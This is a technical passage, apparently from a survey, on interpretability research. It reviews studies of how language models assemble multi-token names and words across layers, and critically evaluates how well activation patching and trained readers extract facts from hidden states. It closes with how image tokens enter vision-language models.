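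## How does a model build one meaning from several tokens?

Many names and words take up several tokens. No single token in "Diana, Princess of Wales" identifies the woman, and Llama 2's tokenizer breaks "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A model has to combine such pieces before it can use the information it has stored about the person or the word. Researchers call this detokenization. It happens mostly in the early layers, where the logit lens works badly, so it is a good test for a method that uses the model's own later layers to decode hidden states.

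### Names, layer by layer

Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave a model a name with no other text and saved the last token's state after each of the first ten layers. They inserted each state into their few-shot description prompt at the layer it came from. The table summarises the readouts for two names.

| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B | "Alexander the Great" in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
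| 1 | A country in the United Kingdom | Great Britain |
| 2 | A country in the United Kingdom | The Wall Street crash of 1929 |
| 3 | A country in Europe | The Great Depression |
| 4 | A title held by queens | Wall Street in New York |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | An ancient Greek ruler |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and her marriage to Charles | – |

Up to layer 3, the readouts for "Diana, Princess of Wales" describe Wales, the meaning of the last token by itself. At layers 4 and 5 they describe a royal title, so information from "Princess of" has probably reached the last token. Only the layer-6 readout describes Diana. The nearest tokens seem to contribute first, although attention can reach every earlier token from the first layer.

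The readouts for Alexander begin with Great Britain because this prompt lets the model extend a name, as it did with "Smith". Ghandeharioun and colleagues interpret the readouts from layers 2 to 4 as covering "the Great", as in "the Great Depression". This interpretation is uncertain because "Great" alone could lead to the Depression as easily as to Britain.

Vicuna processes "Paris Hilton" by combining the pieces of "Hilton" and then combining that word with "Paris". The last token of the name is "ton". The readout from layer 1 was "tony", described as a type of pasta, apparently by association with rigatoni. The readouts from layers 2 to 4 described the Hilton hotels, and those from layers 5 and 6 described the socialite. In Pythia, the last token of "Titanic" is "c". Its first readout was about Apple's cloud storage, and the ship appeared at layer 2.

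Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that a probe could hardly have revealed these stages, because someone training a classifier on "Alexander the Great" would have had to think of Great Britain and the Great Depression as labels beforehand.

The intermediate readouts show what the remaining layers produce from a partly assembled state when nothing else in the prompt identifies the subject. In the original run, those layers could still attend to "Alexander", so the readouts don't show that Pythia takes him for a financial crisis while processing his name. The layer at which the name becomes readable also depends on the procedure. *Superscopes* made the same name readable two layers earlier just by scaling up the vector.

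### How well the descriptions match Wikipedia

To measure the trend, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the 200 most popular and the 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities. They compared each readout with Wikipedia's short description using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. If this series has $c$ words, the readout $r$ words and the reference $w$ words, the usual form of the score is

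$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2c}{r+w}.$$

The score depends on shared phrasing as well as on identifying the right person. "American actor and wrestler" would score 0.67 against "American actor and film producer", even if the two phrases described different men. Two other measures, one based on single words and one on sentence similarity, gave similar trends.

In Vicuna, the scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell. They were much lower for the rare names. The model may have learned too little about these subjects to build a useful state, or it may build one but have learned too little to describe it. The scores don't show which is true, because the same model built the states and described them.

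Ghandeharioun and colleagues also inserted states from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, using learned maps between the two models. For both popular and rare names, the 13B model's descriptions were generally better than those the 7B model produced from its own states. This suggests that the 7B model's states contain enough information to identify some subjects that the model can't describe well itself. But the 13B model also writes better and knows more facts, so part of the improvement may come from its own abilities rather than from information in the states.

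The pattern didn't hold for Pythia, where the 6.9B model scored higher than the 12B model on its own states, and passing states from the smaller to the larger was less effective. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the larger Pythia may favour producing output over processing its input.

The fall after layer 5 could come from placeholder contamination, or the states themselves could already be shifting towards predicting the next token. Layers 6 to 10 are early in a 40-layer model, so contamination seems the more likely main cause for names. However, an experiment on split words found a similar fall even though the placeholder had no earlier states that could interfere.

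### Does the last token contain the whole name?

A hidden state can identify a person without containing the spelling of the name. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested whether the spelling could be recovered from the state of a name's last token. They gave the model only that state, inserted in place of an embedding, and one trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. They trained a separate vector for each layer and counted a readout as correct only if it matched the original name exactly.

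The names came from CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset of sentences with labelled names. Pythia's tokenizer splits 87% of the names in the test set into at least two tokens. Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3 reproduced up to 65% of the names, and states from the middle layers worked best. For comparison, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences from the same texts and trained new vectors. Phi-2 did best, reproducing 9% of these sequences.

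They conclude that language models have specific mechanisms for names. The result supports this, but familiarity could also explain it. A model can often complete a familiar name from partial information, but it has to recover every token of a random sequence. A name's frequency in the Pile also mattered more than its number of tokens, which is consistent with the familiarity explanation.

When Morand and colleagues put the original text back in front of the inserted state, Phi-2's score rose from 64% to 93%, since it could copy the name. For random sequences, the best score was only 19% even with the text restored. They infer that the last token's state doesn't generally store the full spelling of a name, and that the model can use the state to find the name in the text when it needs the spelling. The 65% underestimates how often the state identifies the subject, because "New York City"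 counts as an error if the text said "NYC". The wrong answers were typically close in meaning to the right ones.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* presents Concept Lens, which generates candidate phrases from the source prompt and single tokens that a lens extracts. It then compares the model's representation of each candidate with the original state, instead of asking the model to write the concept from the state alone. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank questions that require several steps, its average Rank@10 score over five models was 36.6% or 54.5%, depending on the lens, against 21.7% for a comparison method. Choosing from a list of candidates makes fluent but invented answers less likely, but the method can't find a concept that isn't on the list.

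### Words in pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether models recognise words that their tokenizers split. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens among them, keeping each token in a typical position so that "ing", for example, still came at the end. They then ran Llama 2 7B on both groups and tried to classify each sequence from the state of its last token, based on whether the four most similar states in the training set belonged to real or nonsense words.

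The classifier's accuracy was near chance in the first layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. It reached only 61% when given the state of the second-to-last token instead of the last. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model detects complete words and not just tokens that often occur together. The test on the second-to-last token shows that a familiar beginning isn't enough, but it can't rule out that the last state marks the full sequence as familiar, which may be much of what recognising a word involves. The classifier's errors also fit this explanation, since it took the rare word "Unitarianism" for nonsense and the invented "nonwith" for a word.

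In their next experiment, they ran the model on a multi-token word after 100 tokens of its original context, saved the last token's hidden state at every layer, and patched each state into the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2 7B wrote the full word in 64% of cases. The rate rose sharply around layers 3 and 4, so the model evidently can't guess the word from its last token alone.

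After layer 7 the rate declined again. The kind of contamination seen with names can't explain this decline, because Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vectors at the model's input, which left no unmodified placeholder states for later tokens to attend to. The states may have shifted towards predicting the next token, or they may have become too different from the embeddings that the first layers normally process.

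For 22.6% of the multi-token words, no layer gave the correct word. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no representation of these words as units. But some failures could come from the readout, because the test used one wording and required the exact spelling, and they don't report trying other vector lengths. Llama 3 8B and Yi 6B recovered a larger share of the words.

The researchers also artificially split words that are single tokens in Llama 2, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Because the model has an embedding for each whole word, they could look for it in the hidden states with a version of the logit lens that compares a state with the input embeddings. Matches with the whole word became common from layer 8 and peaked at over 80% around layer 15, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer. When they introduced typing errors instead, the peak was about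 40%.

### The inner lexicon

Kaplan and colleagues propose that models have an inner lexicon, a store of words that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. In their account, attention first gathers a word's pieces at its last token, and the MLP blocks then retrieve a representation of the whole word. They call the lexicon "soft" because the model may combine several vectors to represent a word and may retrieve the same word at more than one layer.

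The evidence about attention comes from 5,571 two-token words in Llama 2 7B. In layers 1 and 2, the second token attended to the first much more than a single-token word attends to the word before it. From layer 3 to layer 17, it attended less than a single-token word does. Layers are numbered from 0, both here and in the layer 1 account below.

For the MLP blocks, they used words ending in "ing", "ion" and "est", split before the ending, and looked for updates that the lens decoded as the full word. They then deleted those updates, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words that the lens could recover from the hidden states fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had almost no effect. The test is partly circular, because they chose the updates with the same lens that measured the result.

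A second test avoids that problem by measuring the model's answers. Llama 2 7B completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly for 95% of countries when the name was intact and 88% when it was split in two. With split names, deleting random MLP updates reduced accuracy to 74%, and deleting the updates that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The MLP updates therefore affect how well the model can use a split name, as well as how its states look through a lens.

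Kaplan and colleagues also used their finding to extend a model's vocabulary. For each word that the patching test could recover, they took the state at the earliest successful layer, mapped it to the input and output formats, and added it as a new token. They trained two correction matrices and left the model's weights unchanged. Across three text collections, Llama 2 7B then had 10.5% to 14.5% fewer tokens to process. Its next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% before. The later layers can evidently work with one vector in place of a word's separate pieces.

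### What disappears from the last token

If the last token's hidden state comes to represent a whole word, it may no longer need to represent the word's separate tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* tested this with linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At every layer, the researchers trained probes on ordinary text to predict the current token, the three before it and the one after it from a single hidden state. They then tested the probes on the last tokens of names in factual prompts.

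For most tokens, the probes could still recover nearby tokens some way into the network. At the last token of a name, their accuracy dropped steeply in the early layers, even when they were predicting that token itself. For instance, the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars" would lose much of its information about both "Star" and "Wars". Accuracy also dropped steeply at the last tokens of 80,606 split words from Wikipedia, which suggests that the model treats split words and names similarly. It did not drop as steeply at the first and middle tokens of names.

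The researchers used this drop to search for the units that a model stores. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be how far the probability of the correct token at position $t+i$ falls between layers 1 and 9, according to the probes at position $t$. A sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$ then has the erasure score

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}}}{2n+1}.$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ add up how much information each token in the sequence loses about the two tokens before it. $D_{\text{in}}$ counts the loss about tokens inside the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ counts the loss about tokens before the sequence starts. The first term raises the score when the last token loses information about itself. $D_{\text{in}}$ also raises the score, and $D_{\text{out}}$ lowers it. If the tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", the sequence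 "gary" should score lower than the whole word, because "g" also loses information about "Cal".

On 500 Wikipedia articles, this score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% of them were split words or multi-token names. For Llama 3 8B it picked out about 900 sequences, and only 5% were split words or multi-token names. Some of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", perhaps because Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many entries and splits fewer words. The method found less than 2% of the split words in the text, so it can find candidates but can't list a model's whole vocabulary.

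"Erasure" may be too strong a word. Kaplan and colleagues could get Llama 2 7B to write all the pieces of a word from the hidden state of its last token, at layers where a linear probe recovers them poorly. Both results can be true if that state loses the direct, linearly readable record of the pieces but still identifies the word, which later layers can then spell out.

### The layer 1 account

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, place the decisive steps in earlier layers than patching readouts indicate. They compared the single-token forms of 8,933 words in Llama 2 7B with artificial splits, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". They numbered layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the model's second layer.

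Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the state of the split word's last piece and the state of the intact word, both at layer 30 of 32. It tracks the model's predictions fairly well. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. For example, splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" worked, but after "advance" and "d", the model's top predictions included "raft" and "iet", as if the final "d" began "draft" or "diet".

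To separate the work of attention from that of the MLP block, Busigin and Pinter paired one successful split with one failed split that shared a token:

- "po" + "or" succeeds and "err" + "or" fails. The last piece is the same, so the difference has to come from the first piece, through attention.
- "fo" + "lder" succeeds and "fo" + "od" fails. The first piece is the same, so attention has almost the same information to pass on, and the difference has to come from how the model processes the last piece.

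They had over 6,000 pairs of each type. For each pair, they copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed run, and measured how far the failed run moved towards the other word. A score of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the failed run represented the other word as well as the successful run did.

| Copied component, layer 1 | Same last piece ("poor", "error") | Same first piece ("folder", "food") |
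|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 53% | 1% |
| MLP output | Less than 28% | 53% |

Busigin and Pinter infer that attention carries a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and that the MLP block then combines this signal with the last piece's own embedding. Copying the output of three attention heads closed 39% of the gap, compared with 53% for the whole attention output. The three heads' output aligned only weakly with the embedding of the whole word (cosine similarity 0.053), so attention doesn't form the whole word's representation by itself.

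In a control test on pairs of ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the same attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on a measure that works for both. The layer 1 effect is therefore mostly specific to joining pieces of words.

Words split into more pieces took more layers to combine. When Busigin and Pinter copied the last piece's whole hidden state instead of one component's output, 80% of the gap closed by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The pieces in the middle of a word passed information to the last one. The depth also varied between the twelve models they tested. Models that encode relative position with rotary embeddings, such as Llama 2 and Pythia, reached 80% within layers 1 to 5 on two-piece words. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2 and OPT, needed layers 5 to 10. Of the model properties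 they compared, only the type of position encoding matched this difference, but they didn't test whether it was the cause.

They then tried to predict from an early state whether the model would succeed. They took the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity, calculated the average layer-2 state of each group, and used the direction between them:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}.$$

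Projecting a new state onto this direction separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction derived from isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in sentences. These figures exclude the middle 60% of splits, where success is hardest to judge, so a tool flagging problems in all text would probably be less accurate.

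### When is a word assembled, and when can it be read?

The word is complete by layer 2 in one study and takes until layer 15 in another, but the experiments measure different events.

| Test | Model | Layers | What has to be true of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last piece's state into a failed run | Llama 2 7B | 2 for two pieces, 6 for six | It lets the later layers complete the word |
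| "Repeat this word twice" | Llama 2 7B | Best at 5 to 7 | It lets the model spell the word in a new prompt |
| Real or nonsense word | Llama 2 7B | Best at 13 | It differs most between the two groups |
| Comparison with input embeddings | Llama 2 7B | Best around 15 | It resembles the word's own embedding |
| Description prompt, for names | Vicuna 13B | Best around 5 on average | It lets the model describe the subject |

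The test in the first row is the easiest for a state to pass, because the patched run continues from the same position and layer, with 29 layers left to refine the state. A state can pass that test and still be unreadable in an unrelated prompt, where it enters at the input without its neighbours. Requiring it to resemble the word's embedding is stricter still. It therefore makes sense that assembly comes first, readable text a few layers later, and a close match with the embedding last. The two readout tests on Llama 2 7B also used different words, which may explain some of the gap between layers 7 and 15.

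The timing for names fits too, since "Diana, Princess of Wales" is longer than most words, and Busigin and Pinter found that the process takes more layers as distance from the last token increases. But they tested only words that have a single-token form. Names, technical terms and rare words usually lack one, so it isn't clear that the layer 1 account applies to them.

The two accounts differ more directly on what the MLP blocks do. Busigin and Pinter multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. They argue that this rules out the retrieval of stored words, because a lookup would produce a step. The argument is weak because they scaled the block's output, which comes after any lookup, and scaling a retrieved vector would also have changed the state smoothly. The inner lexicon is also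 a soft store, so it doesn't predict a step.

The deletion experiments are harder to reconcile. Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP output after layer 3 hardly mattered, but Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the model's accuracy on capitals by removing a few updates that matched the country's name. The results differ possibly because Kaplan and colleagues chose the updates separately for each word, while Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for all words at once. If "France" depends on one middle layer and "Norway" on another, an average over words would show little damage at either. Removing word-specific updates from Busigin and Pinter's pairs would test this.

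Readouts from patching could also extend the layer 1 account to names and rare words. Busigin and Pinter note that these words would need a different reference because they have no intact token for comparison. The "repeat this word" prompt could supply one by showing whether a patch at layer 1 changes which word the model writes.

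## Can facts about a subject be extracted without training?

Once a model has combined the tokens of a name at the name's last token, later layers can use that token's hidden state to retrieve facts about whatever the name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how often they could extract a chosen fact, without any training, by patching a hidden state into an inspection prompt that was an unfinished sentence.

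They split each fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In their main example, the subject is "United States", the relation is "largest city of" and the object is "New York City". The hidden state supplies the subject, the inspection prompt supplies the relation, and the readout should contain the object.

### The test on GPT-J

To extract the name of the largest city in the United States from GPT-J, Ghandeharioun and colleagues saved the hidden state at the token "States" from a passage that need not mention any city. They then substituted it for the state at "x" in the zero-shot prompt "The largest city in x", which contains no solved examples. They counted the readout as correct if "New York City" appeared within 20 generated tokens.

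The facts came from a collection by Hernandez and colleagues that covers 33 relations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used five Wikipedia passages per subject, each at most 20 tokens long. After they dropped the relations with fewer than 15 items, 12 tasks and 1,453 items remained.

They compared patching with a logistic regression probe, a linear classifier that gives each possible object a probability. They trained one probe per layer on two thirds of a task's items and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third was the test set once. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over source layers, for seven of the 12 tasks.

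| Task | Probe | Patching | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | Patching |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | Patching |
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 | Patching |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 | Patching |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 | Neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | Neither |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 | Probe |

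Patching was significantly better than the probe on six tasks, worse on one, and not clearly different on the other five. This is a strong result for a method that needs no training, but several features of the design favoured patching.

### What the comparison measures

Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept a fact only if GPT-J produced the object within 20 tokens when it read the subject's name in the template, as in "The largest city in United States". This filter excludes facts that GPT-J never learned, but it also means that GPT-J would score 100% on every task if it read the names as ordinary text. The patched state therefore only has to convey which subject it stands for, and GPT-J's later layers can supply the object. The 47.8% for CEOs is how often the state conveyed the company well enough for GPT-J to name its CEO, not how many CEOs GPT-J can name.

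The scoring rule also helped patching. For each source layer, a fact counted as extracted if any of the 28 target layers gave the right answer, whereas the probe made one prediction. Suppose a readout contains the right answer by luck with probability $q$, independently at each target layer. The chance of at least one lucky success is then

$$1-(1-q)^{28},$$

which is about 3% if $q$ is 0.1%, 25% if $q$ is 1%, and 76% if $q$ is 5%. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar readouts, so the real effect is smaller, but it depends heavily on the task. Substances have only three common phases, and a model that named one at random would almost certainly hit the right one somewhere in 28 attempts. The 91.9% for phases is therefore hard to interpret. A particular CEO's name is unlikely to appear by luck, so the lower score on that task is better evidence.

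The probes had very little training data. Six of the 12 tasks had fewer than 40 items, so each probe on those tasks trained on at most 26 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. A probe also can't output an object that is missing from its training data. If Tesla appears only in the test set, "Elon Musk" is probably not among the probe's options. This would explain why the probe did badly on CEOs, where nearly every subject has its own object, and fairly well on phases, where many subjects share one.

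The clearest cases are seven further tasks in an appendix, including capital cities and largest cities. The probe scored 0% on all seven, while patching scored 61.6% on capitals and 67.8% on largest cities. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left these tasks out of the main comparison because they had too few examples to train a probe. Patching's open vocabulary is a practical advantage, but a probe's failure with so few examples doesn't show that the hidden state lacks the information, or that a linear classifier couldn't find it with more data.

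The significance test is also weaker than its p-values suggest. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a paired t-test, with each layer's average accuracy as one observation. They describe a 40-layer model here, but GPT-J has 28 layers, and the published p-values fit a sample of about 28. Layers of one model, tested on the same items, aren't independent observations. A p-value below 0.00001 shows that patching's advantage was consistent across GPT-J's layers, but not how well it would hold for new subjects. With five passages per subject, a task with 40 items might cover only eight subjects.

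### How much the choice of target layer matters

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues repeated six of the 12 tasks on Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Patching averaged 38% on Llama when a correct answer from any of its 32 target layers counted. It averaged about 10% when they inserted only the layer-15 state, and only at the first layer. Part of this drop may come from a poor choice of layers, but a researcher who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 32 readouts is correct.

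In one example of a wrong readout, the source passage was about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, and the inspection prompt asked for the official currency. The readout from layer 15 was about the dirham of the United Arab Emirates. With other wordings, it mentioned the currencies of the Philippines and the Dominican Republic. The prompt led to readouts about currencies, but none of them referred to New Zealand.

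The scores were also unstable. Li and colleagues first ran the Llama test as parallel jobs on separate GPUs. When they ran the jobs one after another, the average score rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute this to randomness in the computation, but scores rose on all six tasks, which random variation would rarely cause. A systematic difference between the two versions of the code seems more likely. Either way, the 11-percentage-point gap is large enough to change how patching ranks against other methods.

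### Would the text alone have been enough?

Li and colleagues call information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To test whether readouts contain any, they gave the same model the source passage and the inspection prompt as ordinary text, with no patching. They also tested LIT, the trained method that reads the states of all the tokens in the passage. The table shows the results for Llama, in percent.

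| Task | Patching | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 79 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 21 | 45 | 58 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 66 | 59 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| Constellation of a star | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| Average | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On Ministral, patching averaged 27%, LIT 61% and text alone 68%. With Llama, LIT was significantly better than text alone on the two athlete tasks, but neither LIT nor text alone had an overall advantage.

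The text-only model read the whole passage, including the subject's name, while patching had to convey the subject through one vector, so scoring lower than this baseline doesn't make patching useless. But the comparison does limit what a correct readout can prove. If "United States" in plain text is enough for the model to name New York City, a readout that names New York City reveals nothing one couldn't learn by asking the model about the passage. The same limit applies to the GPT-J test, where the filter guarantees that the plain text is enough.

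A reader model could answer questions by first recovering the source text from the hidden states, which later papers call text inversion. To test whether the text can be recovered, Li and colleagues trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states. The reconstruction was nearly perfect when the models had the layer-15 states of every token, but with only the last token's state it kept the structure and lost the details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

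Even when Llama answered from text poorly reconstructed from a single state, it scored 44% on currencies and 39% on products, compared with 31% and 32% for patching. Patching did better on both athlete tasks and on constellations, although it had 32 attempts at each answer. The experiment shows that a single state holds enough of the text to answer many of these questions. It doesn't show that patching works this way, since the inverter needed a great deal of training and patching had none.

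### Invented people

To separate a model's knowledge from the text, Li and colleagues needed facts that one model had learned and another hadn't. They made up 72 people with six attributes each (country, food, drink, music, sport and board game), generated about 36,000 biographies and interviews, and trained a copy of Llama, the studied model, on them. They then took the studied model's states on the prompt "My name is", followed by a person's name, and inserted them into a Llama that hadn't been trained on these texts. The inspection prompt was a template such as "The country of origin for x".

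The data has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit what people might guess from the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. The third uses invented names and attributes, including a country called Veloria and a sport called Zephyrball.

The next table covers the studied model that learned the shuffled facts. It shows how often, in percent, the readouts gave the shuffled fact ("taught") and how often they gave the fact from the original list ("expected"). The last column shows how often Llama named the taught fact at least once in 32 attempts without access to the states.

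| Attribute | Patching, taught | Patching, expected | LIT, taught | LIT, expected | 32 guesses, taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 9 | 14 | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Food | 0 | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Drink | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Music | 10 | 39 | 6 | 49 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 41 | 8 | 36 | 19 |
| Board game | 27 | 47 | 1 | 42 | 19 |

LIT gave the expected country for 94% of people and the country that the studied model had learned for 3%. Patching also favored the expected answer over the taught one on music, sport and board games. Patching's scores on the taught facts look better than LIT's, but repeated guessing gave almost the same pattern and also scored best on sport and board games. There are few well-known sports and board games, so 32 attempts will often include the right one. The guessing result is direct evidence that the scoring rule can produce apparent successes.

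The studied model also began as an ordinary Llama, so its state for "Mohammad Aziz" may still carry an association with Pakistan, and a readout of Pakistan could be accurate about the state. The version with invented names avoids this problem because no model could have an earlier association with Veloria. In that version, patching and LIT scored 0% on every attribute, even though the studied model had learned the material well enough to complete between 50% and 92% of the facts, depending on the attribute.

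Li and colleagues then created a larger invented world of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute, and trained the reading model on 160 of those people. On the other 40, patching averaged 35% and LIT 24%. When they replaced the studied model with an ordinary Llama that had never seen the invented world, patching averaged 37% and LIT 27%. If the readouts had depended on what the studied model had learned, these scores would have fallen to zero. The reading model must have used its own knowledge or guessed among the few possible values.

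These tests are convincing about where the answers came from. They are less conclusive about whether the readouts missed something, because the states may have contained little information about the facts. A logistic probe trained on the studied model's layer-15 states for the larger invented world averaged only 25%. A model that has learned someone's favourite food may retrieve it only when the text is about food, so states taken from "My name is" may not contain it.

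### What survives of the original result

In most uses of patching, the same model produces and reads the state, so the reader has the same knowledge as the model being studied. Li and colleagues showed how much this matters in an additional experiment on the model that had learned the shuffled facts, using the description prompt with solved examples. When this model read its own states from the first seven layers, 31% to 35% of the readouts contained the taught fact. When an ordinary Llama read the same states, only 2% or 3% did.

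Self-reading therefore extracts facts, including facts that no one could guess from the name. The comparison also suggests that most of the answer comes from the weights of the layers that run after the patch. This fits Ghandeharioun and colleagues' cautious claim about the method, but not the idea that the vector already contains the fact in a form any competent reader could extract.

The GPT-J experiment still supports the conclusion that a state taken from an unrelated passage often identifies who or what a name refers to, well enough for the same model to complete a statement about it. The accuracy at each source layer and the layer maps also show at which depth the subject becomes identifiable, which a text-only baseline can't. Because of the scoring rule, though, the exact percentages are a poor guide to how reliable a single readout would be.

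Patching yields few facts that one couldn't get by asking the model directly, at least when the text names the subject. It may yield more when the text only describes the subject, as in the two-step question about the creator of Visual Basic Script.

### Later tests with trained readers

*Activation Oracles*, by researchers at Anthropic and several other groups, includes a new version of the invented-people test. The team generated 100 people with shuffled attributes and trained copies of three open models on 500 texts about each person. They then used readers trained only on the unmodified models' states to answer open-ended questions about the copies' states. The input text again contained only the person's name.

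Untrained patching scored about 5%, and the best-trained readers for the open models scored about 14%. A reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although the amount of training data made no measurable difference for that model. The readers had never seen the biographies, so their improvement over untrained patching is evidence that the states contained some information about the taught facts. That information was hard to extract, though. The copies answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, which suggests that the facts were only weakly embedded in the models to begin with.

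*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result. It applied readers trained on four base models, unchanged, to 12 copies of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The readers' explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. If the text included hints, this is weaker evidence than the invented biographies, because a reader could recover a hint about the night sky and guess "moon" from it.

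Text inversion remains a problem for newer readers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) said that text inversion makes these readers hard to evaluate, and they released a set of tests called AObench. In October 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* still cited the findings of Li and colleagues as a limitation of existing benchmarks.

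Zhao and colleagues address a related problem by using separate models to read states and answer questions. The reader turns a state into text without seeing the question, and the second model answers from that text alone. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the text lacked the fact or the second model missed it. But the reader is trained to recover the source text, so a high score doesn't show that it also finds what the inspected model has learned about the subject.

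Li and colleagues suggest a more direct test, using questions that the studied model and the reading model answer differently after reading the same text. If inserting the studied model's state makes the reading model switch to the studied model's answer, the reading model's own knowledge can't explain the switch.

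## Does the method work on images and other input that is not text?

Many models accept images as well as text. A hidden state computed from part of an image has as many numbers as one computed from a word, so in principle a researcher could insert it into a description prompt and have the model describe it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who introduced Patchscopes, left input other than text for future work. Two detailed studies of image states have since used other tools. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, and Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image states with stored text states in *LatentLens*. Both show how far image states resemble language, which probably affects whether patching can decode them, but neither tests an inspection prompt.

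### How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model such as LLaVA, the open model that Neo and colleagues focused on, has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small adapter network converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the language model accounts for more than 95% of the parameters.

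LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down. Its encoder, CLIP, learned to produce similar vectors for images and their captions, and it computes one vector per patch. Attention in CLIP runs in all directions, so a patch's vector can include information about the rest of the picture. The adapter then maps each vector to the width of the language model's embeddings. The 576 results, $v_1$ to $v_{576}$, take up token positions in front of the embeddings $e_1$ to $e_M$ of the user's text:

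$$X = [v_1, \dots, v_{576}, e_1, \dots, e_M].$$

From the first layer on, the language model processes image and text vectors in the same way. Each image position, or image token, has one hidden state per layer, and any text after the image can attend to that position. In the simplest designs, developers train only the adapter, so a language model that learned from text alone can describe photographs.

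### Why a text prompt might or might not read an image token

When a vision-language model describes a picture, its attention heads must carry information from the image tokens to later positions, and its later layers must turn that information into words. A readout longer than one token depends on the same two steps, so a description prompt requires something close to what the model already does.

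One obstacle is that the vectors for image tokens are much longer than those for text tokens. Krojer and colleagues trained adapters for nine combinations of three language models and three encoders, and the image vectors were longer in all nine, often by a factor of 10 to 100. With Llama 3 and Qwen2, some had lengths above 100,000. Later layers can hardly change the direction of such a long vector, so a researcher would probably have to rescale it before inserting it into a text prompt. A single scaling factor may be enough, because the extra length comes from larger values in all dimensions, not from a few extreme ones.

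Image tokens also change less from layer to layer. The cosine similarity between a text token's state and its embedding is often below 0.4 by layer 4, while an image token's similarity to its starting vector often stays above 0.8 until the middle layers. Krojer and colleagues suggest that the encoder and adapter have already combined each patch with its context. The length of the vectors could also explain this.

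An image patch may not correspond to any word, for example if it shows part of a sleeve or the border between two objects. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that next-token training does not push the model to preserve a patch's content at its own position. The training loss applies to the text, so an image token's state only has to be useful to later positions and needn't resemble any word.

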